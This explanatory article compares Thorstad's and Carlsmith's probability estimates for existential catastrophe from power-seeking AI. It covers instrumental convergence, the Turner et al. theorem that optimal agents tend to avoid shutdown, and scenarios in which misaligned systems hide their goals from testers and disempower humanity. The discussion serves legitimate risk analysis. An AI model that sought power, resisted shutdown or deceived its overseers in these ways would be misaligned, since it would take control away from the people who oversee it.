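# David Thorstad's estimate of existential risk from power-seeking AI in his review of Joe Carlsmith's report

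## Carlsmith's six-stage argument and how the reviews were collected

In 2021 the philosopher David Thorstad estimated a 0.00002% chance, or about one in five million, that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The figure comes from his review of a report by Joe Carlsmith, whose estimate was about 5%, or 250,000 times as high.

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. Carlsmith, who has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford, wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that funds work on such risks. (It has since become Coefficient Giving, according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*, a short profile. Carlsmith himself left for the AI company Anthropic, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).)

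*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) examines one route to catastrophe. People build AI systems that plan and act with great skill, and some of these systems have faulty objectives that power over humans would help them achieve. They seek that power, and humanity permanently loses control. Carlsmith calls this danger misaligned power-seeking, which means that an AI gains or keeps power in ways its designers did not intend because of problems with its objectives. He leaves aside other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power for themselves. He also distinguishes misaligned power-seeking from ordinary industrial disasters. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but a capable AI seeking power would actively resist people's efforts to stop it.

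### APS systems and the six stages

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". A system of this kind has three properties:

- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, engineering or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
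- Strategic awareness: its model represents with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans and the environment.

Carlsmith clarified the definition in his replies to reviewers. He told Ben Garfinkel, whose answers appear on one copy of Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, that "advanced" means advanced relative to the world in 2021. An APS system might therefore have little real power in a later world where everyone else's tools and defences have improved too. He also wanted to exclude a system that can produce plans but does not use them to pursue its own objectives.

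Carlsmith's argument has six stages. Each stage after the first is a conditional claim, so anyone estimating its probability assumes that all the earlier stages have come true.

| Stage | Claim, with 2070 as the deadline | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
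| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures | Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
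| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's Timelines figure reflects his forecast of AI progress, informed by other Open Philanthropy studies. He does not argue for the figure in the report, and he invites readers to substitute their own.

Carlsmith uses "incentives" in a weak sense. If people want tables, and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though buyers would prefer fireproof ones. The Incentives stage can therefore hold even if nobody wants strategically aware AI for its own sake, as long as such systems are the most practical way to get valuable work done. His main reason for doubting this stage is that planning and strategic awareness may be less useful than they seem, because collections of narrow, specialised systems could do the same work.

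Alignment difficulty is the most complicated of the six stages because it compares two engineering problems. The first is to build an APS system that would never engage in misaligned power-seeking in the situations it meets after deployment. The second is to build one that would do so at some point, but looks good enough for somebody to deploy. The stage holds if the first problem is much harder than the second. A system that would misbehave only in circumstances it never encounters counts as safe here. Carlsmith thought a fully aligned system would be very difficult to build, but he was much less sure that this weaker standard would be hard to meet. Developers might make a lot of progress by selecting against visible power-seeking during training, and ordinary testing should expose many of the remaining problems unless a system deceives its testers.

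The trillion-dollar threshold for High-impact failures is in 2021 dollars and is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to come first and alert people to the problem, so this stage also requires the response to them to fall short. Disempowerment requires the damage to grow from the scale of several hurricanes to the permanent loss of human control. No single AI system has to take over the world, since the claim is about the combined effect of all of them. The Catastrophe stage would fail if, for example, the AI systems that ended up in charge happened to create a good future. Carlsmith thought that unlikely but said he had not considered this stage at length.

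### From six probabilities to 5%

Carlsmith's overall estimate is the product of the six:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The multiplication follows from the definition of conditional probability. For two claims A and B, the probability of B given A is the probability that both are true divided by the probability that A is true:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), and repeating this step extends the formula to six claims. For example, out of 1,000 equally likely futures, APS systems become feasible in 650. Strong incentives exist in 80% of those, which leaves 520. Alignment is difficult in 40% of those, which leaves 208. The remaining three stages reduce the number to about 135, then 54, then 51.

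The six claims need not be independent, because each percentage is conditional on the earlier claims being true. Someone who thinks a trillion-dollar AI disaster is unlikely in general, but quite likely if people are already deploying misaligned systems, has to enter the second probability, since entering the first would make the product too small.

Carlsmith himself acknowledged that it may be hard to imagine fully what one would believe if the earlier stages had come true. He also worried that people may be reluctant to give any claim a very high probability, in which case each added stage lowers the product. The conclusion could also be true even if one of the stages were false, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. For this last reason, he treated the product as a lower bound and said he would probably add a percentage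 point or two.

To check his estimate, Carlsmith recast the argument in three stages, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.6%, close to his original answer. The check is weak because he chose both sets of numbers and, as he conceded, was used to thinking in terms of six stages.

Carlsmith was unsure of his central estimate, which varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. According to the summary Open Philanthropy gave its reviewers, his most optimistic inputs produced about 0.1% and his most pessimistic about 40%. Thorstad's estimate is 5,000 times lower than the 0.1% figure.

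In May 2022 Carlsmith wrote in a note added to the report that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note has no new figures for the separate stages, so stage-by-stage comparisons with the reviewers have to use his 2021 figures.

### The questionnaire

Carlsmith made the draft public in April 2021, and Open Philanthropy gathered the first reviews over the following months. He published them on 16 December 2021 in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The report appeared on the preprint server arXiv in 2022, though that version's title page is still dated April 2021.

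The first published set had ten reviewers. Several were philosophers, including Thorstad, Christian Tarsney and David Wallace. Others, such as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had worked on AI risk for years. Two reviewers, a software engineer and an academic computer scientist, stayed anonymous. An economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public in this form. Carlsmith added Eli Lifland's review in October 2022, Ben Levinstein's in July 2023, and the answers of a group of superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on short-range questions, in October 2023. The collection spans more than two years, and Carlsmith's own estimate at least doubled in that time.

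The reviewers were not a random sample, so their answers do not show what experts in general believed. Carlsmith noted in the report that the people he talked to most about AI risk were heavily selected for being worried about it. Some of the reviewers belonged to that group, since his acknowledgements thank Garfinkel and Soares for input on earlier stages of the project. The acknowledgements do not name Thorstad.

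Most reviewers filled in the same form of twenty questions. Aschenbrenner's (2021) *Alignment report reviewer questions* is a complete example, dated 10 August 2021, though he notes that it records his views as of about July. For each part of the report, reviewers were given a short summary and asked for objections and, where the part covered one of the six stages, for that stage's probability. A later, separate question covered the overall probability of catastrophe from scenarios in which all six claims are true, so a reviewer's overall figure could differ from the product of the six stage probabilities.

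Open Philanthropy asked reviewers for "rough subjective probabilities", explaining that it wanted only a loose sense of where they stood and that even a rough number is more informative than a word like "plausible". In a footnote, it suggested defining these probabilities through bets. For example, if you would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die comes up 1 than if Kanye West becomes the next president, you think West's chance is below 10%.

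By this test, Thorstad's answer implies that he would value a $10,000 prize paid if catastrophe occurs no more than the same prize paid if one particular ticket is drawn from five million. The definition works poorly at that scale because few people have firm preferences between such small chances. The winner also might not survive an existential catastrophe, and $10,000 would not be worth much to one who did. As the footnote shows, though, the numbers are degrees of belief rather than measured frequencies.

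The form also made it easy to defer to Carlsmith. Reviewers had to read his report first, and the form repeated his six figures and his overall estimate of 5% just before asking for their own overall probability. Aschenbrenner kept three of the six figures unchanged, saying one "seems right to me". Agreement with Carlsmith on a given stage may reflect deference as much as independent judgement. Carlsmith's figures clearly had little influence on Thorstad's estimate.

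Carlsmith wrote replies into several of the completed forms, some longer than the comments they answered. Some of these exchanges show why his estimates differed from a reviewer's. Aschenbrenner, for instance, expected rival countries, companies and AI systems to keep a dangerous system in check, much as competition restrains powerful states today. Carlsmith answered that humans also compete with one another and no single human rules the world, yet chimpanzees are powerless next to humans as a whole. He argued that competition among AI systems would protect people only if people could keep up with them.

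### David Thorstad

Thorstad finished a doctorate in philosophy at Harvard in May 2020 and joined the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, that July. He was working there when he reviewed the report. In August 2023 he moved to Vanderbilt University as an assistant professor. *David Thorstad CV* lists Open Philanthropy among the organisations he has refereed for more than once. Much of his research is on bounded rationality, the study of what it is rational to do with limited time, information and computing power.

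He is also a critic of longtermism, the view that making the long-term future go well is a key moral priority of our time. Existential risk is central to that view because a catastrophe now could cut off everything that might have come later. In an October 2025 interview with podcast host Jacob Haimes, Thorstad said he took up the subject because it was part of the Oxford job. He agrees that the future matters, but disputes the stronger claim that improving the distant future is more important than anything else people could do now, including work on poverty and global health. In the same interview, he objected that arguments about existential risk from AI had drawn philanthropic money away from programmes that save lives today.

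Carlsmith announced in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2023) that he had cut his report to less than half its length. The shorter version became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025), which Thorstad edited with Hilary Greaves and Jacob Barrett. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad contends that Carlsmith's argument depends on a strong form of the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, including power, and that none of the leading defences establishes the thesis in that form.

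## Thorstad's six probabilities and why their product is so small

Thorstad gave a probability for each of the six stages. He was slightly more pessimistic than Carlsmith on Timelines and Catastrophe, but his figure for Alignment difficulty was 400 times lower than Carlsmith's.

| Stage | Thorstad | Carlsmith | Carlsmith's figure divided by Thorstad's | Futures left out of 100 million, on Thorstad's figures |
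|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 75% | 65% | 0.87 | 75,000,000 |
| Incentives | 20% | 80% | 4 | 15,000,000 |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.1% | 40% | 400 | 15,000 |
| High-impact failures | 30% | 65% | 2.2 | 4,500 |
| Disempowerment | 0.5% | 40% | 80 | 22.5 |
| Catastrophe | 98% | 95% | 0.97 | 22 |
| All six | 0.00002% | 5% | about 233,000 | 22 |

The product of Thorstad's figures is:

0.75 × 0.20 × 0.001 × 0.30 × 0.005 × 0.98 ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁷

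As a percentage this is 0.000022%, which Thorstad rounds to 0.00002%, or one in five million. A reader who overlooks the percent sign would get one in 50,000, which is a hundred times too high. Rounding also explains why the table shows a factor of 233,000 while the two stated totals, 5% and 0.00002%, differ by a factor of 250,000.

### Where the gap comes from

Each estimate is a product of six probabilities, so the disagreements between Carlsmith and Thorstad multiply. Carlsmith's probabilities for Alignment difficulty, Disempowerment and Incentives are 400, 80 and 4 times Thorstad's, which together make a factor of 128,000. The other three stages together contribute a factor of only 1.8, nearly all of it from High-impact failures.

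Replacing some of Thorstad's figures with Carlsmith's gives a sense of how much each disagreement matters.

| Carlsmith's figure used for | Thorstad's total becomes | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| No stage | 0.00002% | 4.5 million |
| Incentives | 0.00009% | 1.1 million |
| Disempowerment | 0.002% | 57,000 |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.009% | 11,000 |
| Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment | 0.7% | 140 |

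Thorstad's total would be about a seventh of Carlsmith's if he used Carlsmith's figures for the two premises on which they disagree most. If Carlsmith had changed only his figure for Alignment difficulty to match Thorstad's, his estimate would have fallen from 5% to about 0.013%, or one in 7,800.

Thorstad gives Alignment difficulty a probability of 0.1%, so he is 99.9% sure, given the first two stages, that safe systems will not be much harder to build than deployable unsafe ones. This is a little less extreme than it looks, because he could be right in several ways. Safe systems might be easy to build, unsafe ones might be too obviously unsafe for anyone to want, or safe systems might be only modestly harder to build.

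He was much less confident about what would happen if alignment did turn out to be difficult. In that case, he gave a 30% chance that misaligned systems would do more than $1 trillion of damage, roughly half of Carlsmith's figure. He was confident again about Disempowerment, giving only a 0.5% chance that humanity would permanently lose power even after a trillion-dollar disaster.

Multiplying Thorstad's probabilities for the first four stages gives a 0.0045% chance, or one in 22,000, of a trillion-dollar disaster by this route. Carlsmith's probabilities give 13.5%. The two therefore disagree about large accidents as well as about the end of human control.

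The total is only as precise as its smallest inputs, and few people can tell by introspection whether they are 99% or 99.9% confident in something. If Thorstad had given Alignment difficulty 1% instead of 0.1%, he would still have considered that stage very unlikely, but his total would have been ten times higher.

### His objections

The summary that Carlsmith published with the reviews condenses Thorstad's objections into four points:

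- He wanted more clarity about what agentic planning is.
- He wanted more clarity about how broad a system's strategic awareness has to be.
- He wanted more positive argument for instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals tend to lead agents to seek power.
- He doubted that disempowerment would be permanent.

The summary does not match these points to stages, but the likely matches are fairly clear. The two requests for clarity affect Timelines and Incentives, since both concern building systems that plan and have strategic awareness. Instrumental convergence is Carlsmith's main reason for expecting faulty objectives to lead to power-seeking, so doubts about it lower the probability of Alignment difficulty. Doubts about permanence lower the probability of Disempowerment.

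Garfinkel, another reviewer, helped show why the definitions matter by pointing out that a fully automated corporation might count as planning even if none of the AI systems inside it did much planning. Carlsmith agreed that such cases are awkward. He replied that Google is an agent in some sense, but that anyone who predicted its behaviour by treating it as a very large human would often go wrong. On a loose definition of planning, people almost certainly have incentives to build planning systems, but it is less obvious that such a system would pursue power as a single agent would. On a strict definition, it is easier to imagine the system seeking power, but also easier to doubt that people have incentives to build it.

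Strategic awareness raises a similar problem. A shopping agent has to know that it cannot buy anything with a cancelled card, but this requires far less understanding than knowing how to gain lasting control over its owner. Garfinkel suggested writing the higher standard into the definition, so that an APS system must be able to accurately predict which actions would bring it "very significant, long-lasting power over its users". He also gave an example of why developers might find it hard to leave out such knowledge. A sophisticated autonomous weapon needs to predict the effects of its actions, including whom they will kill. It may be difficult to build one that can do this but cannot work out that killing its overseer would prevent the overseer from shutting it down.

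The term "disempowerment" is open to interpretation. When Garfinkel asked which outcomes would count, Carlsmith included futures in which AI systems don't kill or persecute people but leave them without the resources or opportunities to pursue their own ends. Thorstad's 0.5% is easier to defend if disempowerment means only violent conquest than if it also covers these futures.

### Evidence since 2021 on Timelines and Incentives

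Thorstad and Carlsmith made their estimates before the public release of ChatGPT, and the first two stages are now much easier to assess.

For Timelines, some of the best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long these people take, that it can complete in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

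Progress is slower where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best when a computer can check them. Weak judgement could hold back an AI in politics or military strategy. But an APS system does not have to excel at everything, and engineering is on Carlsmith's list of qualifying tasks. With more than forty years left before 2070, Thorstad's 75% for Timelines now looks too low, as does Carlsmith's 65%.

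Thorstad's 20% for Incentives has held up less well. In December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. The agents can browse the web, send email and make purchases through a user's accounts, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Meta offers a similar agent called Muse. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

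Companies clearly have strong incentives to build systems that plan and act. The evidence about strategic awareness is less direct, because an agent can answer email without understanding how to gain power over people. Thorstad could defend a figure below 100% on that ground, but 20% would be hard to defend, because the stage also holds if awareness comes with the abilities customers are paying for.

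Thorstad's conclusion changes little even if Timelines and Incentives are both certain. His total rises to about 0.00015%, or one in 680,000, while Carlsmith's rises to about 10%. Thorstad's figure for Alignment difficulty is already conditional on both stages, so learning that they are true gives him no reason to revise it. Evidence about whether such AI systems actually seek power could change his figure, because it bears directly on Alignment difficulty.

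### How a missing argument becomes 0.1%

The questionnaire asked Thorstad for his personal probabilities, which he leaves out of his academic papers. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, he explained that the arguments in his papers do not provide adequate grounds for such numbers, that readers start from very different assumptions, and that referees would make him take the numbers out. He prefers to call the arguments for a claim inconclusive and let readers decide how improbable that makes it. He has nonetheless described himself as fairly sympathetic to the Bayesian view that beliefs come in degrees governed by the rules of probability.

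Thorstad added that most of his academic readers are even less confident than he is in the claims he criticises. For example, he said that a journal editor rejected his paper on power-seeking partly because the arguments it examined seemed too weak to deserve a reply, and called some of them "silly napkin-math". This suggests that his scepticism is not unusual among philosophers, though the story comes from him and concerns a single editor.

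Without numbers, a description of risk can fit a very wide range of probabilities. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert, in *David Thorstad*, an episode of their podcast on bioethics, that he does not think existential risk is very high. Someone who put the risk from AI at 0.1% could say the same, though that is thousands of times higher than Thorstad's 2021 estimate.

Thorstad has also questioned how much difference reviews like his make. Bouchard (2026) proposed in *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts* that effective altruist groups commission more outside reviews. Thorstad replied on 28 May 2026 that Open Philanthropy used to do this for some of its better-known reports. He wrote that some of the reviews were unenthusiastic and "there wasn't always action taken", but did not name any report. Carlsmith did engage with his reviewers, though his own estimate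 later went up.

None of the objections in the summary leads to a particular number. Someone who finds the case for a claim too thin might put its probability at 50% or 10%, but Thorstad went as low as 0.1%. Four years later, in his blog post *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), he described reasoning that could lead to such a low number. He argues that some longtermist claims are implausible to begin with and have too little evidence behind them to change that, including the claim that AI poses a significant near-term existential risk that people can do something about. In his view, a strong claim about the future has a tiny probability by default, and anyone who wants to raise that probability needs to supply an extended argument.

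Thorstad gives the example of a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would happily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. People can invent any number of such futures, and most must be very improbable because they exclude one another. At most a hundred incompatible futures can have a 1% chance each.

Thorstad was replying in part to the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell. Chappell's *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) draws on a 2010 paper by Toby Ord and colleagues, who point out that the chance of a mistake in an argument may be far larger than the tiny probability it assigns to a disaster. Thorstad's figure for Alignment difficulty leaves very little room for this kind of mistake. Even a 1-in-400 chance that Carlsmith's 40% was correct would have contributed 0.1%, which is Thorstad's entire figure.

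In his reply to Thorstad's post, Chappell adds that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with. He finds many of Thorstad's assumptions extreme, and he thinks it unfair for one side to treat its starting point as the default and demand that the other do all the arguing.

That objection is strong for Alignment difficulty. The carol example works because the imagined future has countless alternatives, whereas the claim that safe systems are much harder to build than deployable unsafe ones has only one, its denial. Counting possibilities therefore gives no reason to start at 0.1%. It supports a low figure for Disempowerment somewhat better, since permanent loss of control is one specific and extreme way for a crisis to end. For Alignment difficulty, Thorstad needs a reason to think that capable AI systems with faulty objectives would usually not seek power, or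 that developers could easily prevent them from doing so.

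## Thorstad's argument that wanting power does not follow from its usefulness

Thorstad has tried to supply such a reason since the review. Parts 6 to 8 of his blog series "Exaggerating the risks", published in 2023, discuss Carlsmith's report. A working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), followed in November 2024, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* in June 2026. He wrote all of this after giving his probabilities, so he may not have held all of these reasons in 2021. The central idea throughout is that although almost any agent would find power useful, it doesn't follow that almost any agent would try to get it, let alone enough of it to end human control.

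### Three claims about power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a standard statement of instrumental convergence in 2012. He wrote that some means would raise an agent's chances of reaching its final goal for a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad separates the two halves of Bostrom's statement and adds a stronger claim. Applied to power, the three are:

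- Goal Realization: power would make a wide range of agents more likely to achieve their goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity and cause an existential catastrophe.

In his 2023 posts, Thorstad called an early version of Goal Realization nearly trivial because it is true of "humans, superhumans, toddlers, and toads". He complained that Carlsmith had mostly argued for this claim but needed a much stronger one.

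Thorstad illustrates the difference with money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Goal Realization concerns what would serve a goal, while Goal Pursuit concerns what an agent with several goals would actually do, and such an agent may refuse to sacrifice one goal for another. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a stronger claim still. Most people want a salary, few would rob a bank, and almost nobody seeks permanent control of the world, partly because most people find the idea unappealing.

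Some writers do conclude directly from power's usefulness that an AI will seek it. One premise of Leonard Dung's *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* (2024) is that misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity because doing so is useful for a large range of misaligned goals. The bank example shows that this premise needs more support, though not that an AI would have anything like Thorstad's scruples.

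### The argument from misalignment

Defenders of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit often argue that people will soon deploy many misaligned AI systems, and that misaligned systems would probably pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad replies that both claims are plausible only if "misaligned" means something different in each.

Thorstad finds it unsurprising that AI systems would be misaligned to some degree. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear that it would overthrow humanity. The second step needs much worse misalignment, and Thorstad suggests two forms it could take. In "catastrophic underweighting", a system treats human disempowerment as far less bad than it should. In "rapid swamping", a system can come to value some other goal so highly that achieving it outweighs the badness of disempowering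 people. He then asks why anyone should expect developers to build and deploy systems this badly misaligned.

One answer is that developers reward the wrong thing. In an example Thorstad cites, researchers rewarded an agent for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a far more capable system with the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible, which gives every living person tumours to run medical trials. Another answer is that a system may learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. One agent had learned to open chests with keys, but in a place with plenty of keys it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Developers might also miss such faults, because the systems are hard to interpret and a system with bad goals has reason to hide them.

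Thorstad accepts that all of this can happen, but thinks the examples depend on very simple systems. Russell's scenario assumes that the machine receives its goal as a bare instruction and has little idea of what people mean by it. Language models have learned from text on nearly every subject, and any current one can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. Thorstad says no known case comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument needs. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* similarly observes that the classic arguments predate large language models and do not fit their behaviour well, but it does not conclude that the models are safe.

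The 2024 paper describes a related "wise fool problem", in which theorists imagine an agent wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to understand the reasons not to.

However, a swindler may understand what his victims want without caring about it. Thorstad recognises this and treats moral understanding and moral motivation separately, but he insists that anyone who expects a superintelligent AI to lack the motivation has to argue for that claim.

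*Instrumental Convergence*, from the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts from the opposite expectation. It holds that current methods can give an AI an enormous variety of final goals that researchers can hardly predict or shape, and that the danger comes from indifference to people rather than malice. An indifferent AI would be a case of catastrophic underweighting. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how likely training is to produce such an AI, and the green tea and bank robbery examples don't help settle that.

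### The theorem of Turner and colleagues

Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems would tend to seek power. The best-known attempt is *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Thorstad examines a slightly simplified version of it.

Their model has an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each one. Later rewards count for less, at a rate set by a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. The closer γ is to 1, the more patient the agent. They define the power of a state s as:

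Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V*(s) is the total discounted reward from following the best plan that starts there. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the reward the agent can still influence. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. A state is powerful if an agent starting there can expect to do well whatever its goals are.

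Thorstad explains the result with a small environment from their paper. An agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down, and it can never go back. In the right room, it can settle in either of two states or move between them. The left room also has two such states, but the agent can settle in only one of them. After shutdown, it stays in a single state forever. The right room therefore offers the most options and shutdown the fewest.

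Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options have more power on "most" reward functions, and that moving towards them is more often the best choice. "Most" here means that if you reassign any set of rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the reassignments favour the state with more options as favour the state with fewer.

To see why, suppose a very patient agent is choosing between shutdown and the right room, and the rewards 1, 2 and 3 are assigned one each to shutdown and the two states in that room. The 3 falls in the right room in four of the six possible assignments, so going right is best twice as often as shutting down. If the room had 99 states to settle in, going there would be best in 99% of assignments.

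Turner and colleagues concluded from results like these that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else. That conjecture comes much closer to describing a threat to humanity.

### Thorstad's three challenges

Thorstad's first challenge, which he calls "premise shifting", is that the theorem supports a different claim from the one in dispute. If an AI were already trying to disempower humanity, its resistance to shutdown would explain why people could not turn it off, but not why it would try to disempower humanity in the first place. The definition of power does not explain this either, because it covers anything that puts an agent in a better position to achieve its goals, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would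 also seek power in this sense.

The conjecture about resources might fill the gap if keeping options open required taking as much as possible. Thorstad doubts that it does, citing the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people could remove options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to study what an agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. He finds that it would lean towards choices such as keeping its options open and leaving less to chance. But he concludes that it would be no more likely than not to promote its own survival or acquire resources.

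A critic on the forum LessWrong replied that Gallow's models contain no actions comparable to acquiring resources or improving oneself. The critic also said that a model with only one decision is irrelevant, because instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position for later decisions. If the critic is right, Gallow's result offers little reassurance about resource acquisition. Thorstad's objection to the theorem still stands, because it was up to Turner and colleagues to connect keeping options open with disempowering people.

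The second challenge, "threat durability", is that a danger matters less if it is easy to fix. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland. The agent could do things there like count sheep, but it could never leave. If Dreamland had 98 states and the right room had two, 98% of reward assignments would put the highest reward in Dreamland. By the reasoning that made shutdown look unattractive, most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there.

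Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then developers would have a simple way to make AI systems safe. They could instead reply that an intelligent agent would see that all the Dreamland states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad finds this reply reasonable, but it means that counting states doesn't reliably predict what the agent will do, and the original conclusion about shutdown depended on that method. The example is a good objection to the theorem, but it gives no reason to think that real systems would accept being shut down.

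Thorstad calls the third challenge "the motivational inertness of involution". An involution here is a reassignment that swaps the rewards of some pairs of states. If an agent values shutdown at 3, two states in the left room at 2 each, and two in the right room at 1 each, it will shut itself down. If the 3 were swapped with one of the 1s, the agent would go right instead, but it acts on the values it has. The swapped values matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with them.

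Thorstad compares this with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he was never close to having those values. He then adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500. Some crime comes out best in 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four values to the four actions, but he is no more likely to commit a crime than he was before the options were added.

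This is the most damaging of the three challenges, because it applies to any argument that counts possible goals without asking how an agent comes to have them. Evidence about how reliably training produces the values developers intend would help in assessing it. Thorstad believes that a superintelligent agent could learn that disempowering people is wrong even if its training data and its capacity for moral learning were imperfect. That may be true, but his example is his own values, which came from a human upbringing, so it cannot show that training an AI works as well.

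### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith addressed this kind of criticism in a 2024 comment, after a reader pointed out that Gallow, Thorstad and others had made similar points. He acknowledged that instrumental convergence was one of the weakest parts of his report and that others, including Garfinkel, had raised related doubts.

Carlsmith had argued that if an APS system misbehaves in some situations, it will probably seek power in some situations. He still thought this reasonable. But the danger depends on the situations the system will actually face, and assessing those requires asking how hard it is to control its objectives, capabilities and circumstances. His report discusses all three, but he described the discussion as more a catalogue of challenges than a direct argument. He saw no clean argument for expecting dangerous power-seeking from AI systems that could not take over very easily.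 He thereby conceded much of what Thorstad had said.

Carlsmith did not concede that the danger was small. He compared controlling an AI to hiring a contractor called Bob, who wants money for himself. The arrangement works because Bob gets paid, has no access to his employer's bank account and could get into trouble for stealing. Those safeguards might fail if Bob were much better at hacking or avoiding detection. Carlsmith also observed that few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He thought concern should grow as takeover becomes easier, and that something closer to the classic argument applies once an AI could take over very easily in many different ways.

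The cheque example is a good answer to the objection that seeking power usually isn't worth it, but a weaker answer to Thorstad, who would not rob the bank even if he were sure to get away with it. Unlike picking up a cheque, taking control from humanity wrongs people. An AI would have to care very little about that wrong to be tempted by an easy takeover, so Carlsmith's case depends heavily on how hard it is to control an AI's objectives.

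### From a failed argument to 99.9% confidence

In the 2026 paper, Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. This is much weaker than the near-certainty implied by his 0.1% estimate for Alignment difficulty, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose someone is 50% confident in a claim. They think philosophers would certainly fail to find a convincing argument for it if it were false, and would fail half the time if it were true. Learning that philosophers have failed should lower the person's confidence to one in three. To lower it to 0.1%, the failure would have to be 999 times as likely if the claim were false as if it were true. A ratio that high is implausible for a claim about future technology, because convincing arguments are hard to find even for such claims that turn out to be true. An estimate of 0.1% must therefore depend mostly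 on a very low starting probability.

The published argument also fits Thorstad's 0.5% for Disempowerment better than his 0.1% for Alignment difficulty. He says that Disempowerment and Catastrophe require Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Alignment difficulty requires less, because a system can seek power in unintended ways without wanting to rule the world. For example, an AI that would steal from its owner is already misaligned. Even Disempowerment may not require Catastrophic Goal Pursuit in full, since it concerns the combined effect of many systems.

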